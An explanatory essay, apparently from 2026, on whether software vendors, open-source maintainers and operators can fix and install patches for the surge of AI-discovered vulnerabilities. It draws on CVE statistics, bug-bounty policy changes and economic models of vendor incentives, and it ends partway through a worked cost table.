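# Can software markets absorb the flood of vulnerabilities that AI finds?

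## How software flaws are found and fixed, and what AI has changed

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in a program that an attacker can use to do something the program's owner did not allow, such as reading private files or shutting a machine down. Every large program has errors, and some of them are vulnerabilities. A program's vendor is the company that sells or supplies it. An open-source program, whose code anyone may read and reuse, often has no vendor, only maintainers who look after the project, many of them unpaid. The operator is the organisation that runs the software, such as a hospital with a patient database.

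For decades, finding serious vulnerabilities took rare skill, and the customs for fixing them developed around that scarcity. In 2026, AI systems made vulnerabilities easy to find. Fixing them still depends on several groups with separate budgets, and the dispute over whether the market can cope is largely about how those groups will respond to far more work at once.

### From discovery to installation

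Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. When the model found it, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability for which no fix yet exists.

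The finder supplies the resources for the search, which in Anthropic's case meant computing time. In other cases the finder is a vendor's own engineer, a researcher hoping for a bounty (a reward for a valid report), or a criminal. If only criminals find a flaw, operators and their customers bear the loss, possibly for a long time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites an older measurement in which zero-day attacks ran for 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw.

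Someone who suspects a flaw must then show that it is real, usually by producing an input that triggers it. Turning that proof into an exploit, the code or steps that use a vulnerability to attack a system, can take little extra work, so the finder normally reports the flaw privately. Under a custom called coordinated disclosure, the maintainer gets a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the finder publishes the details.

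The custom assumes that nobody else will find the same flaw in the meantime. This used to be a reasonable assumption. By one estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, outsiders rediscover only about 5.7 percent of privately held zero-days in a year. The assumption looks weaker now. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed silence ended. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug they found with an AI model as already public. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, has partly moved to public reporting. Since 26 October, it has taken reports of low and medium severity in the open and kept its private channel for the serious ones, which made up less than a tenth of submissions in recent years, according to *100.000 CVEs*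 (Cornelißen, 2026).

Next, the recipient has to confirm the report. Software companies pay people to do this, but maintainers of volunteer projects do it unpaid, and a bad report can take as long to dismiss as a good one takes to accept. According to Lbath and colleagues, the share of reports confirmed ranges from about 5 percent at curl in 2025 to 97 percent at wolfSSL, an encryption library. False reports waste maintainers' time, and true reports that nobody reads harm operators, who keep running the flawed program without knowing there is anything to defend against.

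Once the flaw is confirmed, the vendor or maintainer writes and tests a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. The vendor pays its engineers for this work, usually on a product that customers have already bought. In one study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7 percent did not fully remove the flaw. Fixing a flaw can also take months. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to vendors with a 120-day deadline, and its advisories show both the day it reported a flaw and the day of release. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of these advisories and found that the median gap stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, though it covers only 28 cases. Google's Chrome browser team is faster, with a median in 2026 of 36 to 45 days for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for reports that name an AI system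 as the finder.

Then the vendor releases the patch, normally with an advisory and a CVE, the number that identifies a disclosed vulnerability in a public catalogue. The patch protects operators who install it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Anthropic's researchers showed in June that Mythos Preview could turn public patches for browser engines into working exploits within hours. An operator who has not installed the patch by then may be worse off than before the release.

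Operators have to install patches at their own expense, and those who delay are not necessarily being lazy. They must learn that a patch exists, find every machine that needs it, check that it breaks nothing, and often take a service offline to apply it. In large enterprises, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of machines, and Verizon found that organisations had fully remediated only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Patching costs have grown this year. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos found. In mid-November, outages struck Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week, and press reports suggested that hurried patching was itself breaking systems.

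The people most exposed to a late patch are often the operator's customers. A patient whose records leak did not choose the hospital's software and has no say in when the hospital updates it. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Vendors can also create externalities by shipping late or faulty fixes, and finders can do so by publishing flaws too early.

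Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw and the maintainers patched it, but a firewall whose operator has not installed the patch is still open to the attack.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but, unusually, did not put it on general sale. The company reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, it named a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the error. Anthropic also named a set of flaws in the kernel, or core, of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The model had chained these flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of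 a machine. Maintainers had patched all the named flaws before the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

Project Glasswing was the plan for using the model defensively. It gave access to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and five other launch partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Credits pay for running the model, so most of the money went towards finding flaws and whatever repairs the model itself can make, rather than to the people who handle the reports.

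Outside checks support the company's account of its model. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6 percent of them, according to a survey by Lbath and colleagues. AI's role in this work also began before April. By October 2025, the survey reports, AI agents had already found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. Mythos Preview added expert-level reliability on code that specialists and testing tools had examined for years.

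Restricting the model only briefly delayed wider access to similar capabilities. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download and run. In Anthropic's comparison, it built complete browser exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Since 6 October, Anthropic has also opened its most capable models to security professionals who qualify under a three-tier verification programme.

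### The numbers

The catalogue of CVEs gives the longest-running count of disclosed flaws, and in 2026 it more than doubled. Lbath and colleagues worked from the full public list as it stood on 31 October:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records published, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% (full year) | 56% (July to October) |
| Records naming an AI system as finder | 268 (full year) | 2,290 (January to October) |
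| Distinct finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |

The monthly count also rose within the year, from 4,302 records in January to 16,949 in October. On 13 November the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 records for the year so far. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning, so the date of the 100,000th record depends on the tracker. CVE.ICU's total for all of 2025 was 48,150.

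Forecasters underestimated this increase. In February, FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast*. In June it raised the figure to about 66,000. SecurityBrief quoted Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, as saying that the collective ability to find flaws had changed and that software had not suddenly become less secure. By the end of September, the year's total had reached 72,800, already more than the revised forecast for the whole year. If November and December match October, the 2026 total will be near 124,000, above the top of the February range.

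Microsoft's monthly security releases have grown in the same way. The May release fixed nearly 140 vulnerabilities, many of which the company attributed to its own AI investments. The June release fixed more than 200, the most on record at the time, according to the training organisation SANS, and the July release fixed 622. By early October, the largest single updates from any vendor contained as many as 1,000 fixes. *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (Wilson, 2026) cites that figure mainly to argue that defenders can learn very little from it.

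### What the counts leave out

Wilson has a point, and it applies to CVE totals too. A CVE record shows that somebody published a flaw on a certain day. The number of records can rise or fall for several reasons while the danger stays the same.

Of these causes, changes in record-keeping are the best documented. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) traces most of the unexpected growth through the end of April to two organisations that assign CVE numbers. The code-hosting company GitHub went from 785 records in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026, partly by numbering old flaws that had appeared only in its own database. VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that nobody else has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Gamblin concluded that the growth came from the catalogue catching up rather than from an explosion of vulnerabilities. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the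 AI epoch* (2026) also lists backlog clearing among the causes, along with the growing supply of software.

A clerical backlog at two organisations was a reasonable explanation for the spring, but it fits the autumn much less well. Over the ten months to October, records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, after growing by no more than 1.3 times in any year since 2019. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose only 1.6 times. GitHub and VulnCheck still contributed heavily, but so did Oracle, Microsoft, Chrome and the Linux kernel. The backlog cannot explain why Oracle and Microsoft are suddenly disclosing so many flaws in their own products. Lbath and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that vendors are scanning their own code with AI, which would explain these disclosures.

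It is harder to tell how much of the surge AI caused. Records that list an AI system as finder make up only 2.4 to 2.8 percent of each quarter's total, and VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs up to 9 November. But most records list no tool, so these figures are lower bounds. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes AI drives most of what his firm sees. The true share could be anywhere between those small percentages and a majority. Epoch AI, a research group, also points out that more people are now looking for flaws, partly because of the attention.

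Some flaws never enter the catalogue, or enter it late. Anthropic says Glasswing has identified over 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The number of published CVEs is far lower, at 442, because publication usually waits for a fix. By early November, maintainers had fixed 25 percent of the flaws that an outside firm reviewed before they were reported, and 5 percent of those Anthropic reported directly. Publication also depends on staff schedules. In early 2026, 43 percent of CVEs appeared on a Tuesday or Wednesday, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that publication often dips because people are on holiday or ill.

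Vendors also differ in which flaws they number. The Linux kernel team gives a CVE to almost any bug that might conceivably matter for security, and *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) notes that the team knows some of these are not vulnerabilities. Linux topped the vendor table for the first half of 2026 with 2,308 CVEs. Alongside those figures, the kernel developer who posts as gregkh complained that other vendors submit only the flaws they choose to. Both practices distort comparisons between companies. The measured growth in vulnerabilities also depends on who is counting. Flashpoint, a security firm that gathers disclosures from its own sources, recorded a rise of only 8 percent in the first half of 2026 in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, while CVEs were running nearly 50 percent ahead of the year before.

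Duplicate reports, by contrast, can make the CVE count understate maintainers' workload. A flaw should get only one CVE number, however many people report it. If three people report the same PHP error, the catalogue grows by one, but the maintainers have three reports to read and three people to deal with. As more people use similar models to search the same popular code, the workload can grow faster than the CVE count.

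The usual scoring system rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how complex the attack is and what privileges it requires. Lbath and colleagues found that the share rated critical or high was rising, even when they compared only the same issuers and the same types of flaw. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reported that the share rated critical had roughly halved. Both findings can be true because "high" is a much larger category than "critical", but either one alone is misleading. A score also describes only what an attacker could do with a flaw and doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting it. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) therefore recommends setting patching priorities by evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact.

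By that standard, the flood is much smaller. VulnCheck finds that attackers have used about 1.4 percent of this year's CVEs, a stable share, which came to 1,363 entries in its own list by mid-November. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a stricter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to it up to 27 November, 45 percent more than the 224 it counts for 2025. Both counts have risen, but at different rates. The total number of CVEs has doubled, so a stable share means that VulnCheck's count has roughly kept up with publication, while CISA's has grown much more slowly. But nobody can tell operators in advance exactly which flaws will be listed.

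The last gap concerns code that AI writes. AI tools now produce a good deal of new software, and if that software is full of flaws, new vulnerabilities will keep appearing however fast anyone fixes the old ones. CVE totals can't show whether this is happening, because they count old and new mistakes together. Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code for most Linux kernel records but for only 2 to 3 percent of the rest. Within that limited sample, finders reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. People introduced those older bugs. There is little evidence about how fast new ones are being added beyond warning signs, such as a benchmark on which a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while repairing code.

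### What "absorb" means

A rising CVE total or a record number of patches can't show whether the market is coping, because these counts measure only publication. Software markets absorb the flood if, without public intervention, vendors and maintainers fix confirmed flaws and operators install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws.

In that definition, "confirmed" excludes false reports, which take up time but need no patch. A patch counts only once it is installed, however promptly the vendor shipped it. "Without public intervention" rules out new liability laws, legal duties to patch and government funding, but allows anything private parties do for their own reasons, such as a bank hiring contractors, an insurer demanding updates or an AI developer donating money to maintainers.

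No software market has ever fully met this standard. In each year since 2022, between 24 and 30 percent of the flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication were already on the list by the day of publication, so attackers were exploiting them before most operators could act. A fair test is whether the number of flaws that attackers exploit before the fix is installed stays level or falls as confirmed flaws multiply. Anyone who trusts the market has to explain who will pay for the extra confirming, patching and installing, and why they will do it in time. If someone instead proposes a law, an insurance condition or a subsidy, they have to identify the step at which the work stalls and show that the remedy changes what the people responsible for that step do.

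## The case that the market will cope

The case for leaving the problem to the market draws on economists who study vendors, computer scientists who work on proofs, the people who ship Linux and the head of an insurance company. Between them, they argue that vendors already have reasons to fix flaws, because investors and customers punish those that don't, and that AI is making flaws cheaper to fix as well as to find. They also argue that firms have begun to reorganise around the extra work, and that attackers are in a weaker position than the headlines of 2026 suggest.

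### Reputation and disclosure

A vendor usually gets paid before anyone finds a flaw in its product, but the risk of a fall in its share price may give it a reason to keep spending on the product afterwards. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal tested this with an event study in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007). They gathered 147 announcements of flaws from newspapers and industry sources, and compared how the vendors' shares moved with how they would have been expected to move given the market as a whole. On average, a vendor lost about 0.6 percent of its market value, or some $860 million, per announcement. Losses were larger for severe flaws, small vendors and vendors in competitive markets. They were also larger when the vendor had no patch ready on the day of the news. This last result best supports the case that the market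 will cope, because it means investors were punishing slowness as well as the flaw itself.

Those announcements were made when a flaw in a well-known product still made the newspapers. If each of the 622 flaws fixed in Microsoft's July 2026 release had reduced the company's market value by 0.6 percent, almost none of that value would have been left, so investors clearly treat such batches of fixes as routine. They may still punish a vendor that has no patch ready, but the 2007 figure can't be used to estimate by how much. Penalizing announcements also gives vendors a reason to hide flaws.

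Disclosure takes that choice away from the vendor. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) measured its effect with records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT/CC, a centre that passed reports to vendors. Disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors fixed severe flaws sooner, and open-source suppliers were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors were also quicker to fix flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because the centre communicated better with them and did some of the analysis.

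A later analysis in The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, reused the 2001 to 2003 data to plot how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws survived before a patch. The unadjusted curves did not support the popular belief that vendors patch faster when flaws are made public. But the comparison isn't a fair test, because public flaws also differ from private ones in other ways. The 29-day figure therefore depends on how well Arora and colleagues adjusted for those differences. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), Ashish Arora, Chris Forman and others found a different source of pressure on vendors, who patched faster when more of them shared the same flaw.

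The Zero Day Initiative's record is more useful for judging the present day. The median vendor has used most of the 120 days allowed to fix a vulnerability but has stayed within them every year since 2016, so vendors seem to respond to a deadline.

Neither kind of pressure has much effect on a supplier with no traded shares and no customers. Even the small vendors in Telang and Wattal's sample were publicly traded companies. The maintainer of a volunteer project may care a great deal about its reputation, but still have no money to hire a second engineer when vulnerability reports double.

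### Cheaper defence

Vendors can use the same models that find flaws for attackers to search their own code before release, when operators don't have to install a patch. Vendors have some advantages in that search because they have the source code, the tests and the engineers who wrote the program. One fix also protects every customer who updates.

The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier made a version of this argument in May 2026, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* on Schneier on Security. He gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and has fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them against updated copies. Schneier expects automatic finding and fixing to become a normal part of writing software. The search is also getting cheaper, and he notes that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller,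 less expensive models.

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, has long argued for going further and proving that a whole class of bug is absent. Testing shows only that a program behaved properly on the inputs somebody tried, while a formal proof covers every possible input. An engineer writes a precise property, such as that the program never writes outside the memory it has reserved. Someone then writes a machine-readable proof that the code has this property, and a small program checks each step. If the proof passes, nobody needs to hunt for bugs of that kind in that code again. Chlipala's group has done this for the arithmetic inside encryption software, and Google's Chrome browser uses the resulting code.

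Formal verification is rare because it takes so much work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, whose developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken around 20 person-years. AI could make the method more common by writing the proofs, and this would be safer than having it write ordinary code. A bad patch can slip through unless a person or a test catches it, but the proof checker rejects a bad proof no matter who or what wrote it.

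A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down, though, and that property can be the wrong one. Scale is also an obstacle. The Linux kernel has some 40 million lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, and its developers didn't write them with proof in mind. Even a proved replacement doesn't protect anyone until operators install it.

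Schneier thinks AI will favour defenders in the end, because models that get better at writing software will write more secure software. But he expects a more dangerous period first. Finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing one. Many systems can't be patched, and the owners of many others never install patches.

I think the long-term argument and the short-term danger are compatible. The argument is mostly about software that people have yet to write, while the danger comes from software already running in hospitals, factories and home routers, some of which will stay there for many years. Schneier doesn't say when the changeover will happen. If it takes ten years, attackers will have got to many of the old flaws first, so the market will have produced safer software without absorbing the flood.

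### Firms are already adapting

Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, is speeding up its kernel updates in response to AI. Since 2023 it had released a full update every four weeks, with an urgent one in between if needed. It adopted that schedule after criticism of its slow response to Zenbleed, a processor flaw, according to *Ubuntu speeds up kernel security updates as AI finds more CVEs* (Sneddon, 2026). In September 2026 Canonical announced a two-week cycle, with a new cycle starting every week, so that a tested kernel comes out weekly.

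Pogorelec (2026), in *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule*, describes how Canonical prepares each release. Canonical takes a snapshot of the code on a cutoff date, spends the first week building kernels and checking that they start and run, and spends the second on certification and on tests for anything the update might have broken. It also aims to publish a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure, where a safe one exists. Canonical attributes the weekly schedule to the growing number of CVEs and the demand for faster fixes, in an announcement quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Canonical sells support and security subscriptions, so it is presumably responding partly to demand from paying customers, as companies in a working market do.

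Canonical has shortened the wait for kernel fixes, but a fix that makes the cutoff still takes two weeks to reach users, and one that just misses it takes nearly three. AI models can turn a public patch into an exploit within hours. Canonical has decided not to cut its testing. Operators who can't wait may take the kernel after the first week, before certification, but they are then responsible for any faults in it. November's outages, which press reports linked to hurried patching, suggest this is a real risk.

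The platforms that run bug bounty programmes for vendors have also made it harder to take part, because AI made it easy to submit plausible reports. Bugcrowd, which cited a 334 percent rise in its queue over three weeks, announced permanent bans in March 2026 for people who mass-submit weak reports. Cantina asks for a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Some software projects have restricted their own bounties too. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of each bug, and curl closed its bounty in January.

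This could be a market correcting itself. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, built a model to ask whether such rules leave the vendor better off. In the model, honest researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. If a researcher wins, the vendor pays a bounty. If an attacker wins, the vendor suffers the damage. A researcher takes part only if the expected reward, less the cost of searching, covers the trouble of complying with the platform's rules. The vendor then tries to keep this total low:

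*expected damage from attackers + bounties paid + β × researchers' total search effort*

The last term is the cost of triage, the work of reading and checking reports, and β sets how much of that work each unit of searching creates. Stricter rules drive some researchers away, which reduces bounties and triage. But the rules don't restrict attackers, who never use the platform and now face less competition, so expected damage rises.

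Oyama and colleagues tightened the rules enough to cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9, while the vendor left its bounty unchanged. The costs are in the model's own units:

| Triage burden (β) | Vendor's cost, loose rules | Vendor's cost, strict rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

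Strict rules start to benefit the vendor once β passes about 0.21. Below that, they do more harm to a vendor with more to lose. With no triage burden, raising the damage per successful attack from 30 to 100 increases the harm from the rules from 1.18 to 11.01. A vendor that can freely adjust its bounty gains nothing from the rules in the base case, because it could reduce the number of researchers by paying less. The platform may not notice the harm to the vendor, because each remaining researcher faces fewer rivals and wins more often, which improves the platform's figures for individual success even as the vendor's protection gets worse.

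These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't measure a real market. The model contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of rules meant to stop them. It also assumes that attackers usually find severe flaws first. With more plausible assumptions, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the rules help at some triage burdens where they hurt in the base case. If attackers and researchers mostly look for different flaws, driving researchers away matters even less.

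Still, the model shows a problem that the optimists have to answer. The platform sets the rules, but the vendor bears the extra damage, and its customers bear more that never appears in either company's accounts. A filter that removed only junk reports would avoid the trade-off, but such filters are hard to build. Oyama and colleagues cite a case from the security firm GitGuardian, whose reports of leaked private keys earned nothing because the people checking them wanted proof of exploitation, which would have required carrying out an attack.

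The most hopeful news comes from the Linux kernel, although much of the press coverage overstated it. In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees its releases, called unusually large test versions part of a "new normal" and attributed the volume of fixes to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. In November The Register reported that he saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked. His own words, reproduced in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), were more guarded. Alexei Starovoitov, who leads work on BPF, a part of the kernel, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true". He thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that the tide "may" be starting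 to turn.

If Starovoitov is right, the backlog in BPF is shrinking, which is a better sign than a fall in the number of reports would be. But BPF is only one part of one project. In the same week Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, told the kernel mailing list that he would stop reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains, because he could not keep up with AI-generated patches. He told The Register that he used to see such patches once a week and that they now make up half of what he reviews. More AI-written fixes won't help if the people who must approve them are reviewing less. Hendrix and Faler also record a much gloomier forecast from that week, of a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months and too little time to patch critical infrastructure. The Express attributed it to Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief.

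### Who holds the better cards

Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest Group, disputes that AI has given attackers the advantage. He told an insurance conference in June 2026 that the industry was in the same arms race as before AI and that the "good guys" had more of the advantages. According to *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026), he said the frightening case studies all assumed a company with no defences that did nothing in response. He also argued that criminals can use what others develop but can't build a model like Mythos themselves. He accepted that phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access) would get a little easier, but thought it very unlikely that hackers would use AI to bring down a service like Microsoft's Azure cloud.

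He is right that a flaw in one program is not yet a break-in. A company may detect the intruder, limit how far they can get or restore its data from backups. His argument about building models is weaker now, because a criminal no longer needs the resources to build one. Since August, criminals have been able to download GLM 5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview at building browser exploits.

Williamson's view deserves some weight because an insurer that misjudges the danger pays for it in claims. But an insurer can raise its prices or change its terms when a policy comes up for renewal, so his view only needs to hold until then. His confidence rests partly on the "excellent tools" that Everest and its clients are using, and it may not apply to a small firm with no insurance and one overworked IT manager.

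Software trade groups make a related argument against new liability laws. They argue that if customers could sue over flaws, vendors would spend money on lawyers and paperwork that could have gone to repair. This is most persuasive for small vendors, since the cost of defending a lawsuit doesn't shrink in proportion to the size of the company. But it assumes that vendors would otherwise spend the money on repair. A vendor that loses nothing by patching late might just as easily spend it on new features or pay it out to shareholders. Even if liability is a bad remedy, the market may still need a different one.

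Most of the optimists' evidence comes from organisations such as Microsoft, Mozilla and Canonical, so the gap between large and small suppliers affects it too. Even the Linux kernel is an unusually favourable case among open-source projects. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* points out that the kernel has plenty of people, while most projects have few resources.

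Some of what the large organisations have learned should carry over to small vendors. A small vendor can rent the same models to scan its code, and if it builds its product on Ubuntu, it gets Canonical's faster kernel fixes. It can't so easily hire people who know its code well enough to judge whether a patch is safe. The results from Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers suggest that having such people matters a great deal. Anthropic bore the cost of finding the flaws it reported, and by early November maintainers had fixed only a minority of them, though some of the reports were recent and maintainers may yet get to them.

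## The case that the market will leave too many flaws unfixed

A competent and honest vendor may still leave a dangerous flaw unfixed if fixing it would cost more than the vendor itself stands to lose. People who doubt the market think this happens all the time, and they were saying so long before AI. Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days* reports that Niels Provos, who has run security at Google and Stripe, shares this view. He thinks companies already had more vulnerabilities than they could handle before the current panic, and he blames incentives more than technology.

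### Who pays when a system fails

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings. His best evidence came from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to pay attention. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

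These countries' banks probably differed in other ways too, but how much they spent on security can't explain the result. Anderson's general lesson was to expect problems wherever the party that could protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails. Most software is like this, because the vendor can fix a flaw but operators and their customers bear most of the loss if it doesn't.

Vendors that sell access to software running on their own servers are a partial exception. *Patching the Cloud*, a study of when such vendors release and patch their products, notes that they bear more of the cost of defects than vendors whose customers run the software themselves.

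### Careful vendors get little reward

Customers could correct this by paying more for safer software, but only if they can recognise it. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof to show what happens when they can't. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will offer $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. No good cars are sold, even though buyers would have paid more for a car they knew was good.

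A vendor that spends an extra year on careful engineering is like the owner of a good car. Its costs are higher, but buyers can't easily tell its product from its rivals', since every vendor claims to take security seriously. Independent testing could help, but Anderson found that it can fail when the vendor chooses the tester. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor pays for the evaluation and can shop around for the evaluator who will ask the fewest questions.

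Bahman Sistany's *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that a vendor that scans its product with AI and ships it anyway may know of hundreds of flaws that the buyer has never heard of. The gap in knowledge was smaller when nobody had looked. But buyers can now scan products too, and outsiders need less experience to do it. According to Lbath and colleagues, people whom no earlier CVE record had named received 70 percent of the credits for finding flaws in 2026. A large bank could use such scans to choose between suppliers, but a dentist's office probably won't, so the lemons problem is likely to last longest among small customers.

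Software companies also profit more from speed than from care. Anderson argued that software markets tend to have one big winner because a program becomes more valuable as more people use it, extra copies cost almost nothing to make, and customers find it expensive to switch. The first company to enter a market can therefore keep it for years. He summed up the resulting habit as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational.

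*Sell First, Fix Later*, a mathematical model of this choice, gives vendors another reason to release early. Developing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers need it or a million, so a vendor can release a buggy product and repair it once the market has grown. Early release can be good for society, because customers get a useful program sooner, and a monopolist in the model ships later and with fewer bugs than would be best. But it also lets attackers use the flaws until they are patched.

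### One operator's patch protects another

Operators also have less incentive to prevent harm to others than to themselves. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computers, but are unlikely to pay even $1 to stop their computers being used to attack Amazon.

Terrence August and Tunay Tunca modeled this in *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006). Each user decides whether to use a program and whether to bear the cost of patching it. An unpatched machine can infect others, and its owner ignores that harm when deciding. In an early account of the work under the same title, Tunca (2004) reported that users settle into two groups, one that patches and one that uses the program without patching, which makes the network less safe for everybody.

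GovTech's *Using Software Security Patches* recounts how the Code Red worm spread through homes and companies in 2001 because too few people had installed a patch for a hole in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released the patch less than a month earlier.

August and Tunca then compared four policies: letting users decide, requiring them to patch, paying them a rebate for patching, and taxing use of the program. For paid software, rebates work best when patching is costly and the security risk is high. If either is low, it's best to let users decide. For free software, a tax usually works best, because it discourages use by the people least likely to patch. Requiring everyone to patch does not help, because it drives away customers who would rather drop the program than patch it.

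So the model supports the claim that the market fails, but it doesn't support much regulation. Tunca told GovTech that vendors could serve both themselves and their customers by making patches easier and more reliable, without mandates or taxes. August, Dao and Kim (2018) proposed that vendors charge customers for the right to delay updates and give a discount to those who accept automatic ones, which vendors could also do on their own. Neither remedy helps much with open-source software, because volunteers have no sales revenue to fund better patches and would struggle to collect a fee for delaying updates to code that anyone may copy.

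The model fits worms particularly well because they spread from machine to machine. By contrast, an intruder who steals records from one hospital and stops there harms that hospital's patients but may not harm other hospitals.

### When fixing pays

A simple rule puts the vendor's side of the argument into numbers. A vendor that cares only about its own money fixes a flaw when

*s × p × N × L > C*

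Here *p* is the chance that attackers exploit the flaw within a year, *N* is the number of customers, and *L* is the loss to each customer if the flaw is exploited. Multiplying these three gives the customers' total expected loss. The vendor bears a share *s* of that loss through lost sales, a lower share price or compensation. *C* is the cost of fixing the flaw. For simplicity, the rule assumes that an attack hits every customer and that a fix would have protected them all.

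Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers, each of whom would lose $2,000. The vendor bears 10 percent of any loss, and a fix costs $200,000.

| Situation | *p* | *C* | Users' expected loss | Vendor's expected loss | Does it fix the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5% | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | No |
| AI makes attacks more likely | 15% | $200,000 | $3,000,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
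| The rush to patch also doubles costs | 15% | $400,000 | $3,000,000 | $300,000 | No |

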